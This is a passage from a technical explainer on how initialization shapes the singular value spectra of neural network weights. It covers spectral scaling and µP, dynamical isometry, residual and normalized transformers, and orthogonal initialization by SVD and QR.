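At finite sizes these are worst-case bounds, because they depend on the shortest and longest neurons. Among 1,376 neurons with 512 weights each, the shortest and longest are typically about 10 percent below and above the average length. The bounds then allow singular values from about 0.58 to 2.9, while the actual values lie close to the range 0.64 to 2.64.

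The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be below 1, so there must be fewer neurons than weights per neuron. The 512-by-1,376 matrix meets this condition if its rows are neurons, with $\lambda$ equal to 0.37 and limits of 1.61 and 0.39. If its columns are neurons, as in the paper's own notation, $\lambda$ is 2.69 and the lower limit is $-0.64$, which is useless as a bound. This can be fixed by counting only the 512 singular values given by the shorter side, for which the lower limit is $\sqrt\lambda-1$, or 0.64. This fix doesn't help with a square matrix, whose lower limit is zero, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the smallest singular values of a square attention matrix.

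Qiu and colleagues say these limits justify the effectiveness of normalized Gaussian initialization, which seems too strong. The ratio between the upper and lower limits is the same for any matrix of independent Gaussian entries, including a standard one. The normalized scheme adds a scale that depends only on the matrix's proportions, not its size, but Xavier initialization does this too.

### Scale and width

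With a fixed standard deviation of 0.02, the spectral norm is about $0.02(\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}+\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}})$, so it doubles when both dimensions of a layer are multiplied by four. The following table gives the predicted spectral norms of the MLP matrices that take a token's vector as input in the Llama models from Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

| Model | Inputs | Outputs | Standard | Xavier | Normalized |
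|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 512 | 1,280 | 1.17 | 1.95 | 2.58 |
| 130M | 768 | 2,048 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 2.63 |
| 350M | 1,024 | 2,816 | 1.70 | 1.94 | 2.66 |
| 1.3B | 2,048 | 5,376 | 2.37 | 1.95 | 2.62 |

The Xavier and normalized columns change slightly because the matrices have slightly different proportions. The standard column doubles from the smallest model to the largest, and it exceeds the Xavier column once a matrix's rows and columns total more than 5,000. A comparison of standard and Xavier initialization on a small model therefore can't be applied to a large one, where the standard matrix may have the larger singular values.

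The layer's outputs grow in the same way. If the inputs have a root mean square of 1, as they do after a normalization layer, standard initialization gives outputs with a root mean square of $0.02\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$. This is 0.45 for 512 inputs and 1.81 for 8,192. Under the normalized scheme it is 1 at every width.

In attention the effect is stronger because two weight matrices enter the calculation. A transformer scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector, produced by one matrix, and a key vector, produced by the other, and usually dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The initial scores then have a standard deviation of about $s^2n$, where $n$ is the model's width, the number of entries in each token vector. With $s=0.02$, that is 0.2 at width 512 and 3.3 at width 8,192. Attention weights are proportional to $e$ raised to the score,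 so a token whose score is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.2 times the weight of an average token in the narrow model and about 26 times in the wide one. The wide model would thus start with its attention concentrated on a few arbitrary tokens, unless it used smaller weights or normalized the queries and keys.

For a square layer, a standard deviation of 0.02 is within a factor of two of $1/\sqrt n$ at any width $n$ from 625 to 10,000. Many language models have widths in this range, which may be why the constant is still used.

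Normalization layers also compensate for part of the error. Ji and colleagues show in a simplified model that transformers need these layers even with variance-preserving weights, such as those of Xavier or He initialization, because attention and residual connections also change the size of signals. When the normalization layer comes before a weight matrix, as in the blocks they study, it fixes the size of the matrix's inputs but not its outputs. The scale of the last matrix in a component therefore determines how much that component initially adds to the signal in the residual connection.

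### The size of an update relative to the weights

The initial scale also determines how much one training step changes a layer's weights relative to their size. Suppose Adam trains a matrix with 512 inputs and 1,376 outputs at a learning rate of 0.001. On the first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own absolute value, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by 0.001, regardless of the weight's size. This change is 5 percent of a typical weight under standard initialization and 2.3 percent under the normalized scheme.

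The outputs can change far more than this. Suppose the batch contains a single example $x$ with Gaussian entries of variance 1. The gradient for the weights is then $gx^\top$, and each weight moves according to the signs of $g_i$ and $x_j$. When $x$ passes through the updated layer again, the 512 small changes in a neuron's weights all push its output the same way, moving it by about $0.001\times512\times0.8\approx0.41$, where 0.8 is the average absolute value of an input. A typical output was 0.45 under standard initialization and 1 under the normalized scheme, so one step changes the outputs by roughly 90 percent and 41 percent, respectively. A large batch would reduce the effect because many of the signs would differ between examples.

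When a normalization layer directly follows the matrix, the initial scale only adjusts the effective learning rate, at least until training or weight decay changes the size of the weights. Multiplying $W$ by $c$ leaves the network's outputs unchanged but divides the gradient by $c$. With plain gradient descent, the step is $c$ times smaller and the matrix $c$ times larger, so the relative change falls by a factor of $c^2$. Adam cancels the change in the gradient's size, so the relative change falls only by a factor of $c$. An experiment that uses one learning rate for all initialization schemes can therefore make one scheme look better merely because that learning rate suits it.

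### The spectral scaling condition

The example above shows why the size of individual weights is a poor measure of an update. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, propose using the spectral norm instead, for both the weights and the updates. They want the typical size of the entries in each hidden layer's output (its features), and the amount a training step changes them, to be independent of the network's width. If the change shrinks toward zero as the network becomes wider, the hidden layers stop learning, and if it grows, training becomes unstable.

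A vector of $n$ entries of typical size 1 has length about $\sqrt n$. To turn an input of length $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ into an output of length $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$, a matrix has to stretch it by $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$. This leads to the spectral scaling condition

$$s_{\max}(W)=\Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\right),\qquad s_{\max}(\Delta W)=\Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\right),$$

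where $\Delta W$ is the update and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors that do not depend on width".

The spectral norm is an upper limit on stretching, so the argument holds only if the stretch of real inputs also comes reasonably close to it. A Gaussian matrix stretches a fixed input by about $s\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}}$, while its spectral norm is about $s(\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}+\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}})$. If there are at least as many outputs as inputs, the input gets at least half of the maximum stretch. A gradient descent update from a single example, $\Delta W=-\eta\,gx^\top$ with learning rate $\eta$, stretches $x$ by its full spectral norm, because it has only one nonzero singular value and the corresponding input direction is $x$.

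Larger batches produce updates with more than one nonzero singular value, but Yang and colleagues found that a few still dominate. They measured the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm and gives a rough count of the strong directions. In small photograph-classifying networks with hidden layers of 300 neurons, the updates had a stable rank below 10 even for large batches. A Gaussian 512-by-1,376 matrix has a stable rank of about 198 under any of the three initialization schemes.

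This difference explains how small changes in the weights can have large effects. In a square layer with 10,000 inputs, a random matrix with spectral norm 1 has entries of order 0.01, while an update with spectral norm 1 and a single strong direction has entries of order 0.0001. The update changes each weight by about 1 percent but can alter the output as much as the original matrix did. Some earlier optimizers make the Frobenius norm of each update proportional to that of the weights. Yang and colleagues point out that this rule treats weights and updates as if their spectra had similar shapes. Keeping the change in features constant would require dividing the update by the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension.

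The condition can be turned into a recipe for Gaussian weights and gradient descent:

$$s=\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}}\min\!\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\right\}\right),\qquad \eta=\Theta\!\left(\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}\right).$$

The formula for $s$ follows from the upper edge of the spectrum. The learning rate follows from the requirement that a useful step should change the loss by an amount independent of width. That change is roughly the product of the spectral norms of the update and the gradient, since both have few strong directions. If the update has norm $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$, the gradient must have norm of order $\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}/n_{\text{out}}}$, and $\eta$ is the update's norm divided by the gradient's. The result is equivalent to the maximal update parametrization, or µP, an earlier set of rules for scaling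 up networks with a much harder derivation. Engineers use µP to tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

Standard initialization fails the condition because the spectral norm of a square layer grows with the square root of its width when it should stay constant. The normalized and Xavier schemes meet the condition in hidden layers whose ratio of inputs to outputs stays fixed as width grows. The condition only constrains how the norm grows with width, so it can't be used to choose the best scheme at a particular size. For a matrix with 512 inputs and 1,376 outputs, the target is some constant times 1.64, and the spectral norms of 1.19, 1.94 and 2.64 are all compatible with it.

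The normalized scheme fails in layers with far fewer outputs than inputs. A final layer that takes 4,096 inputs to 10 classes would have weights of typical size $1/64$ and a spectral norm of about 1.05, whereas the target is of order 0.05. The problem doesn't show before training, because the layer stretches a random input by only about 0.05. But training tends to align the inputs with the matrix's strongest directions, which can make the outputs about 20 times larger. The recipe above avoids this by making that layer's initial weights about 20 times smaller. Yang and colleagues make this criticism of what they call the standard parametrization, meaning LeCun, Xavier or He initialization with one learning rate for all layers, which is different from standard initialization with its fixed 0.02. Xavier initialization also shrinks the weights, and therefore the features, of a first layer with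 a fixed number of inputs as the number of outputs grows.

The same authors trained networks of different widths on one task, using either µP or the neural tangent parametrization, an older rule popular in theoretical work. Both rules start hidden layers with weights of size $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$, so their initial spectra are alike. Under µP, the relative change in the features and in the weights' spectral norm stayed about the same at every width. Under the neural tangent parametrization, both changes shrank as width grew, so a good initial scale in the hidden layers was not enough to prevent this. The results differed because the two rules set different learning rates and final-layer scales. Rescaling the network's output, with a matching change in the global learning rate, turns one rule into the other.

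The theory assumes that the batch size doesn't grow with width, the nonlinearities roughly preserve the size of signals, and updates don't cancel the existing weights. It doesn't constrain the singular values below the largest, so a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all equal, meets the condition as well as a Gaussian one if its scale is right.

Chickering (2025), in *The Spectral Maximal Update Parameterization in Theory and Practice*, credits µP with making different layers learn at the same rate and estimates that implementing it correctly could save millions of dollars on a large training run. The nGPT transformer keeps its weight vectors at length 1 throughout training, whereas the normalized scheme does so only at the start. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, report that nGPT trains quickly, but that its best learning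 rate still changes with the model's width and the length of training. They fixed this by modifying µP using alignment exponents, which describe how the match between inputs and weights changes as a network grows. Normalizing the neurons throughout training therefore does not remove the need for a rule that sets the size of updates.

An initialization scheme can satisfy the condition on the weights only at step zero. According to *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, today's fastest optimizers follow the stability rules only in part, and a model's internal values gradually drift out of the safe range. The paper's optimizer holds the spectral norm of each weight matrix at a fixed value proportional to $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$ and limits each update in the same norm, so the scale set at initialization lasts throughout training.

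## How depth compounds the spectra of single layers

A matrix whose singular values lie between 0.9 and 1.1 changes the length of any input by at most 10 percent. If fifty such matrices follow one another, and the strongest output direction of each is the strongest input direction of the next, and likewise for the weakest, the stack stretches one input by a factor of $1.1^{50}\approx117$ and shrinks another to $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$ of its length. The ratio between these two factors is about 22,800. The directions of random matrices don't line up like this, so the spread of the stack's singular values grows much more slowly, but it still grows with every layer.

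### The input-output Jacobian

If an input changes slightly, by $\delta$, the network's output changes by about $J\delta$. The matrix $J$ is the input-output Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input. Layer $l$ of a plain network computes the sums $h^l=W_lx^{l-1}+b^l$ and applies a nonlinearity $\phi$ to each of them. By the chain rule, $L$ layers give

$$J=D_LW_L\,D_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots D_1W_1,$$

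where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes $\phi'(h_i^l)$ of the nonlinearity. For ReLU, a slope is 1 if the neuron's sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. For tanh, it is close to 1 for small sums and close to 0 for large ones, where the function flattens out.

The backward pass multiplies gradients by $J^\top$, which has the same singular values as $J$. A layer in the middle of the network receives its gradient through only the layers above it, so $J$, the longest product, is the most demanding case. If all singular values of $J$ are close to 1, a condition called dynamical isometry, the network passes on every small difference between inputs, and every gradient, at nearly its original length. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) took the term from earlier work on linear networks and calculated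 which nonlinear networks can achieve it.

### Criticality

A weaker requirement is that the mean of the squared singular values stays at 1. Let all layers have the same large width $n$, and let $\sigma_w^2$ be the mean squared singular value of each weight matrix. For independent entries, this is $n$ times the variance of one entry. The sums in a wide random layer behave like Gaussian numbers, and their variance usually settles within a few layers at a fixed value $q^*$, which depends on the nonlinearity and on the scale of the weights and biases. Each layer then multiplies the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian by

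$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\mu_1,\qquad \mu_k=\mathbb E\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}Z)^{2k}\big],$$

where $Z$ is a Gaussian number with variance 1, so $\mu_1$ is the average squared slope. After $L$ layers the mean is $\chi^L$. It vanishes exponentially with depth if $\chi<1$ and explodes if $\chi>1$. A network with $\chi=1$ is critical.

Half of the slopes in a ReLU network are 1 and half are 0, so $\mu_1=1/2$ and criticality requires $\sigma_w^2=2$, which is He initialization. PyTorch's default for linear layers has $\sigma_w^2=1/3$ and therefore $\chi=1/6$, which would reduce the mean squared singular value of a plain 50-layer ReLU network to about $10^{-39}$. Tanh networks have a curve of critical settings instead of a single one. Larger random biases push more neurons into the flat parts of tanh, and larger weights can compensate for the smaller slopes.

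Criticality preserves the length of a gradient only on average over all directions. Murray, Abrol and Tanner (2021), in *Activation Function Design for Deep Networks*, explain that a critical network can still fail if the backward pass confines gradients to fewer and fewer directions, because the early layers can then change only in those directions. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, object to variance rules on similar grounds, since a scheme that sets every weight to 0 or 100 could satisfy such a rule with the right probabilities.

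### Products of square Gaussian matrices

The simplest critical network is linear, so that all slopes are 1 and $J$ is just the product of the weight matrices. If these are square and Gaussian with $\sigma_w^2=1$, the mean squared singular value of the product is 1 at every depth. The largest squared singular value, in the limit of wide layers, is

$$\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}\approx eL,$$

so it grows linearly with depth, and the largest singular value grows with the square root of depth. Bjorck and colleagues quote the full density of the squared singular values $x$, in terms of an angle $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi/(L+1)$:

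$$\rho_L(x)=\frac{1}{\pi x}\,\frac{\sin((L+1)\theta)\,\sin\theta}{\sin(L\theta)},\qquad x=\frac{\sin^{L+1}((L+1)\theta)}{\sin\theta\,\sin^{L}(L\theta)}.$$

Near zero, the density rises like $x^{-L/(L+1)}$, so a larger share of the singular values lies there as layers are added. Integrating the density gives the following values.

| Layers | Largest singular value | Median singular value | Share above 1 |
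|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.81 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.033 | 15% |
| 50 | 11.7 | 0.00000003 | 5% |
| 100 | 16.5 | $9\times10^{-16}$ | 3% |

The median falls almost exactly as $2^{-L/2}$. After 50 layers, about 5 percent of the directions account for nearly all of the mean square, and the network shrinks most of the others almost to zero.

If the layers are much wider than the network is deep, a fixed input nevertheless keeps roughly its original length, because its components along the few strong directions grow enough to offset the shrinking of the others. But the outputs for different inputs all lie near the same few directions. For layers of width 1,000, the stable rank of the product, a rough count of its strong directions, is about 7 after 50 layers, compared with 250 for a single matrix.

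If the strongest directions of all 50 matrices had lined up, the largest singular value of the product would have been $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, instead of 11.7. Because the directions are random, the strongest output direction of one matrix is an ordinary input direction for the next, which on average doesn't stretch it.

Bjorck and colleagues conclude that Xavier and He initialization produce ill-conditioned products of weight matrices regardless of their constants, which affect only the scale of the product. They base this on linear networks, but nonlinear networks with Gaussian weights are no better conditioned.

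### The variance formula

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, derived a formula that covers both the nonlinearity and the weights. In a critical network, the squared singular values of $J$ have mean 1 and variance

$$\sigma^2_{JJ^\top}=L\left(\frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1^2}-1-s_1\right).$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of the second and fourth powers of the slopes, and $s_1$ is a series coefficient (not a singular value, despite the notation) that describes the weight matrices. This coefficient is 0 for random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all equal, and $-1$ for square Gaussian matrices.

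The derivation relies on free probability, a theory of large random matrices whose order of multiplication matters. Two such matrices are freely independent if, roughly speaking, the directions of one are random relative to those of the other. Gaussian and random orthogonal weight matrices meet this condition because their singular vectors point in random directions. For a symmetric matrix $X$ with no negative eigenvalues, let $m_k$ be the average $k$-th power of the eigenvalues. The S-transform of $X$ is

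$$S_X(z)=\frac{1+z}{z\,M_X^{-1}(z)},\qquad M_X(z)=\frac{m_1}{z}+\frac{m_2}{z^2}+\cdots,$$

where $M_X^{-1}$ is the inverse function. The S-transform of a product of freely independent matrices is the product of their S-transforms, which gives

$$S_{JJ^\top}(z)=\big(S_{D^2}(z)\,S_{W^\top W}(z)\big)^L.$$

From this one can recover the entire spectrum of $J$ numerically, but the variance requires only the first two terms of each series. Near $z=0$,

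$$S_X(z)=\frac{1}{m_1}\big(1-v_Xz+\cdots\big),\qquad v_X=\frac{m_2}{m_1^2}-1.$$

The relative variance $v_X$ is the variance of the eigenvalues divided by the square of their mean. Multiplying two such series adds their relative variances, so each layer adds $v_{D^2}+v_{W^\top W}$. The first term, the relative variance of the squared slopes, is $\mu_2/\mu_1^2-1$. The second term, the relative variance of the squared singular values of one weight matrix, is $-s_1$, which equals 1 for a square Gaussian matrix.

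In the formula, the scale of a weight matrix therefore affects only $\chi$, which has to be 1, and the shape of its spectrum affects only $s_1$. The formula also shows how much random singular directions reduce the variance. If all layers shared the same singular directions and had independent singular values along them, the factors $1+v$ would multiply, and the variance for 50 linear Gaussian layers would be $2^{50}-1$ instead of the 50 given by the formula.

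The formula applies to networks whose layers all have the same width. If the widths differ in a Gaussian network, the weight matrix of layer $l$ contributes the input width divided by the width of layer $l$, instead of 1. For example, a hidden layer four times as wide as the input contributes 0.25.

### ReLU and tanh-like networks

The next table shows the formula's results for critical networks of 100 layers. Hard tanh is a simplified tanh that leaves numbers between $-1$ and 1 unchanged and sets numbers outside that range to the nearer endpoint. Erf is a smooth function with a similar shape.

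| Nonlinearity | Spread from slopes, per layer | Variance, orthogonal weights | Variance, Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| ReLU | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Hard tanh, $q^*=1$ | 0.46 | 46 | 146 |
| Erf, $q^*=0.1$ | 0.030 | 3.0 | 103 |
| Hard tanh, $q^*=0.1$ | 0.0016 | 0.16 | 100.2 |

Orthogonal weights give a linear network perfect isometry, because a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. In a ReLU network, they only halve the variance of the squared singular values compared with Gaussian weights. At large depth $L$, a ReLU network with orthogonal weights has a largest squared singular value of about $eL$, the same as a linear network with Gaussian weights.

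The slope of ReLU depends only on the sign of a neuron's sum. Half of the slopes are therefore zero at any scale of the weights and biases, even when the sums are small, so the first layer alone sets half of the singular values of $J$ to zero. The rest must then be larger to keep the mean square of all of them at 1.

Hard tanh has slope 1 for inputs between $-1$ and 1, and slope 0 outside that range. The fraction of neurons with inputs in the range is $p=\operatorname{erf}(1/\sqrt{2q^*})$, and the slopes add $1/p-1$ per layer to the variance. As $q^*$ approaches 0, $p$ approaches 1 and this contribution disappears. The variance of an orthogonal network can therefore be held constant at any depth if deeper networks use smaller biases and, with them, $\sigma_w$ closer to 1.

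In 2018, Pennington and colleagues showed that the whole spectrum then converges to a fixed shape as depth increases. If the variance is held at 1/4, three quarters of the singular values in a hard tanh network equal about 1.13, and the rest are spread between 0 and 0.82. In an erf network, all the singular values lie between 0.57 and 1.56. Smoothed or shifted versions of ReLU also have such limits, because they are approximately linear near zero.

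With Gaussian weights, no nonlinearity can keep the spectrum stable as depth increases, because neither relative variance can be negative and so the slopes can't cancel the spread that the weights contribute. Pennington and colleagues conclude that, among weight distributions that stay the same as depth increases, only orthogonal matrices with a common scale allow a stable spectrum. This is the strongest theoretical argument for initializing plain networks with equal singular values. The same three researchers found in their 2017 experiments that 200-layer networks learned faster when they were closer to isometry. According to the formula, a nonzero spread would also keep the variance bounded if it shrank in proportion to $1/L$.

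Using a very small $q^*$ to approach isometry makes signals almost vanish and the network start out nearly linear. Murray and colleagues propose enlarging the linear range of the nonlinearity instead. They prove that with orthogonal weights the spread depends on the ratio of the bias variance to the square of that range, so the biases don't have to shrink. They also point out that a network with the absolute value as its nonlinearity can have perfect isometry and still train badly. The slopes of the absolute value are all $1$ or $-1$, so $J$ is exactly orthogonal if the weights are. But the function maps a number and its negative to the same value, and after many layers very different inputs give nearly identical outputs. This problem doesn't show up in the Jacobian, which describes only tiny changes around one input.

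### Residual connections

With a residual connection, a block computes $x+f(x)$, and its Jacobian is $I+F$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $F$ is the Jacobian of $f$. The input-output Jacobian becomes a product of matrices that can all be close to the identity:

$$J=(I+F_L)\cdots(I+F_1).$$

The singular values of $F$ do not determine those of $I+F$. *Chaos in reason* (2026), a study of signal propagation in language models, expands the squared length of the output as

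$$\|(I+F)\delta\|^2=\|\delta\|^2+\|F\delta\|^2+2\,\delta^\top F\delta.$$

If $F$ is small, the last term is usually larger than the second, and its sign depends on the angle between $\delta$ and $F\delta$. A branch that multiplies an input's length by 0.1 can make the block's output 10 percent longer than the input, 10 percent shorter, or almost the same length.

Orthogonal weights therefore lose their advantage over Gaussian ones. Suppose $F=\epsilon Q$, where $Q$ is a large random orthogonal matrix and $\epsilon$ is small. All singular values of $F$ are equal, but those of $I+F$ range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. If $F$ is instead a square Gaussian matrix with the same mean squared singular value, the range is about $1-1.41\epsilon$ to $1+1.41\epsilon$. The variance is $\epsilon^2/2$ in both cases, because the wider Gaussian range has fewer values near its ends. Over many successive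 blocks, only this variance matters, much as the sum of many small random numbers is approximately Gaussian whatever their individual distribution.

Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way*, proved this for wide and deep networks whose branch weights have a variance proportional to $1/L$. The spectrum of $J$ depends on a single number $c$, which is the mean squared singular value of $F_l$ added up over all blocks. The squared singular values of $J$ lie between

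$$z_\pm=\Big(1+c\pm\sqrt{c(2+c)}\Big)\,e^{\pm\sqrt{c(2+c)}}.$$

At any large depth, the singular values of $J$ range from 0.60 to 1.66 for $c=0.125$, from 0.22 to 4.6 for $c=1$, and from about 1/1,100 to 1,100 for $c=10$. The spectrum of $J$ still depends strongly on the scale of the weights, but not on the shape of their spectra, so Gaussian and orthogonal weights of the same scale give the same spectrum.

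ReLU is no longer an obstacle either, because the identity path carries the components that ReLU blocks. Tarnowski and colleagues adjusted the weights of fully connected residual networks to give $c=0.125$ with each of several nonlinearities, including ReLU and tanh. The measured spectra were nearly the same across nonlinearities, both with 10 blocks and with 20.

Another initialization, from *Dynamical Isometry for Residual Networks* (2022), makes all the singular values of a ReLU block exactly 1, even in a narrow network. It arranges the weights in pairs of opposite sign, so that one ReLU in each pair passes what the other blocks. The usual limit on ReLU networks therefore comes from combining ReLU with weights that lack this structure.

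The compounding returns if every block multiplies the identity path by a matrix. Hyper-connections, a recent variant of residual connections, carry several parallel streams and mix them with a learned matrix. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that the product of these matrices over many layers can explode or vanish. *mHC* (2025) proposes keeping every mixing matrix doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix has a spectral norm of 1, and so does any product of such matrices.

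This constraint prevents growth but not shrinkage. If two streams exchange 10 percent of their content at each layer, the mixing matrix has singular values 1 and 0.8. The average of the streams stays the same, but 50 layers of mixing alone shrink the difference between them to about 0.00001 of its original size.

### Normalization layers

The result of Tarnowski and colleagues requires smaller branch weights in deeper networks. Standard initialization does not shrink the weights for deeper networks, but in most language models a normalization layer at the start of each branch has a similar effect.

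A pre-norm block computes $x+f(\text{Norm}(x))$. The normalization gives $f$ an input of standard size, so every branch adds an output of about the same size to the signal. With random weights, these outputs are nearly perpendicular to the existing signal, so their mean squares add, and the mean square of the signal, $q$, grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. Since the normalization divides by $\sqrt q$, it also divides the Jacobian of the branch by $\sqrt q$. The mean squared singular value of $F_l$ therefore falls roughly as $1/l$, and its sum over all blocks grows only with the logarithm of depth.

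Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, worked this out for transformers. Let $m$ be the mean square of what one MLP adds to the signal and $a$ the corresponding amount for one attention layer deep in the network. Each MLP multiplies the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian by $1+m/q$. An attention layer leaves it nearly unchanged, because it averages over many tokens, but it does add to $q$. Between block $b$ and block $B$, the mean squared singular value grows by a factor of about

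$$\left(\frac Bb\right)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta=\frac{m}{m+a}.$$

If all weights have the same standard deviation and the MLP is four times as wide as the token vectors, $m$ is twice $a$ and $\zeta$ is 2/3. The standard deviation and the width of the model cancel out. Gradients then grow in length by a factor of only 2.2 between blocks 10 and 100. Alekseev measured this growth in an image transformer with 128 blocks, and the results were typically within 25 percent of the theory in the middle and later blocks. *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks through Partial Jacobians* (2021) had found the same kind of slow growth in simpler residual networks with normalization, whatever the initial scale of the weights.

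Some recent transformers replace the normalization with a function like tanh, which flattens out as the signal grows. The mean squared singular value of the branch then falls only as $1/\sqrt l$, and gradients grow roughly exponentially in the square root of depth. This growth rate depends on the weight scale and has no upper limit, so these models are more sensitive to initialization, as Alekseev also observed in training.

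The Jacobian of a pre-norm block can come so close to the identity $I$ that the block hardly transforms its input. *Mix-LN* (2024) gives this as the reason deep layers contribute little in language models. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) measures a block's distance from the identity as the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian minus $I$, and finds that deeper models use their layers less effectively. The older post-norm design normalizes after adding the branch to the signal, so it also rescales the identity path. According to *Mix-LN*, these rescaling factors multiply across layers and make gradients vanish in the early layers.

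Batch normalization, which is common in image networks, standardizes each feature over a batch of examples. Tarnowski and colleagues show that inside a residual branch it changes only the value of $c$. Without batch normalization, the 110-layer residual network that Bjorck and colleagues studied had output features as large as 100 at initialization, even with inputs of normal size and Xavier-initialized weights.

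In a deep pre-norm transformer, most blocks start as the identity plus a small matrix, and to a good approximation only the scale of that matrix affects the Jacobian. A uniform spectrum therefore helps much less here than in a plain tanh network. The approximation is poor in the first blocks if the signal starts small. When token vectors have width 768 and entries with a standard deviation of 0.02, the first MLP adds an output whose mean square is hundreds of times the mean square of the token vectors, so the identity is initially the smaller part of the sum.

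The residual connection also does not help gradients reach the weights inside a branch. The gradient for an MLP's first matrix passes through the transpose of its second, and the gradient for the value matrix in attention passes through the transpose of the output matrix. Directions with small singular values in these later matrices slow learning in the earlier ones, but the spread comes from a single weight matrix and does not compound with depth.

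## Uniform-spectrum initialization and the reasons for it

Uniform-spectrum initialization keeps the random directions of a Gaussian matrix but not its singular values. The method draws a Gaussian matrix $W$, computes the decomposition $W=USV^\top$, replaces every singular value in $S$ with 1 and multiplies the factors back together. The standard deviation of the draw has no effect, so starting from standard or Xavier initialization gives the same result.

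The 2-by-2 matrix that introduced the singular value decomposition had singular values 2 and 0.5. Replacing both by 1 gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0.8&0.6\\-0.6&0.8\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.96&-0.28\\0.28&0.96\end{bmatrix}.$$

The new matrix rotates every input by about 16 degrees without changing its length. It is orthogonal, meaning its columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and the same is true of its rows.

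### The QR route

Most software produces such matrices with the cheaper QR decomposition. It writes $W=QR$, where $Q$ has perpendicular columns of length 1 and $R$ has only zeros below its diagonal. By hand, one would rescale the first column of $W$ to length 1, subtract from the second column its component along the first, rescale what is left, and continue in this way. For the matrix above, this gives

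$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}0.74&-0.68\\0.68&0.74\end{bmatrix},$$

a rotation by about 43 degrees. The two methods disagree because $UV^\top$ is the orthogonal matrix closest to $W$, while $Q$ depends on the order of the columns.

For random Gaussian matrices, the two methods can still return different results from the same matrix, but their outputs have the same distribution because both make every orthogonal matrix equally likely. For the singular value decomposition, this follows because rotating a Gaussian matrix does not change its distribution. *Sampling the eigenvalues of random orthogonal and unitary matrices* (2020) gives the same result for QR, provided the diagonal entries of $R$ are positive.

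Standard QR routines don't guarantee this. Flipping the signs of a column of $Q$ and the matching row of $R$ leaves the product unchanged, so the signs depend on the algorithm. Mezzadri, in *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups*, generated 10,000 complex 50-by-50 matrices with an uncorrected routine. Their eigenvalues should have been spread evenly around the unit circle but were not. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.init* includes the correction, which multiplies each column of $Q$ by the sign of the corresponding diagonal entry of $R$. Without it, the singular values would still equal 1, but the directions would have the wrong distribution.

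### Rectangular matrices

A rectangular matrix that isn't square can have perpendicular unit vectors as its columns or as its rows, but not both. If a 1,376-by-512 matrix $W$ has all its singular values equal to 1, its 512 columns are perpendicular unit vectors, so $W^\top W$ is the identity. Its 1,376 rows can't all be perpendicular to one another, because each has only 512 entries. $WW^\top$ therefore leaves vectors in a 512-dimensional subspace of the output space unchanged and maps vectors perpendicular to that subspace to zero.

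The table shows what this means for a layer whose singular values are all 1. The typical sizes are for random inputs and gradients with entries of typical size 1.

| Layer | Input directions erased | Typical output entry | Gradient directions erased | Typical entry of the passed-on gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 to 512 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 512 to 1,376 | 0 | 0.61 | 864 | 1 |
| 1,376 to 512 | 864 | 1 | 0 | 0.61 |

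A matrix with a uniform nonzero spectrum erases only as many directions as its shape requires. If its singular values are all 1, a widening layer preserves the length of every input but spreads it over more entries, so the entries are smaller on average. If a linear MLP widens from 512 to 1,376 dimensions and narrows back to 512, with all singular values equal to 1, its output has 37 percent of the input's mean square, compared with 79 percent under Xavier initialization. Rectangular layers therefore often need a common singular value other than 1.

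### From orthogonal initialization to POET

The idea is much older than its current name. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, proposed random orthogonal matrices as a low-compute substitute for pretraining. At the time, researchers often trained each layer to reproduce its own input before training the whole network on the task. Saxe and colleagues worked out that in a linear network this pretraining pushes the singular values of the weights toward 1. The singular values of a random orthogonal matrix all equal 1 from the start, but its singular vectors, unlike those of a pretrained matrix, are unrelated to the data.

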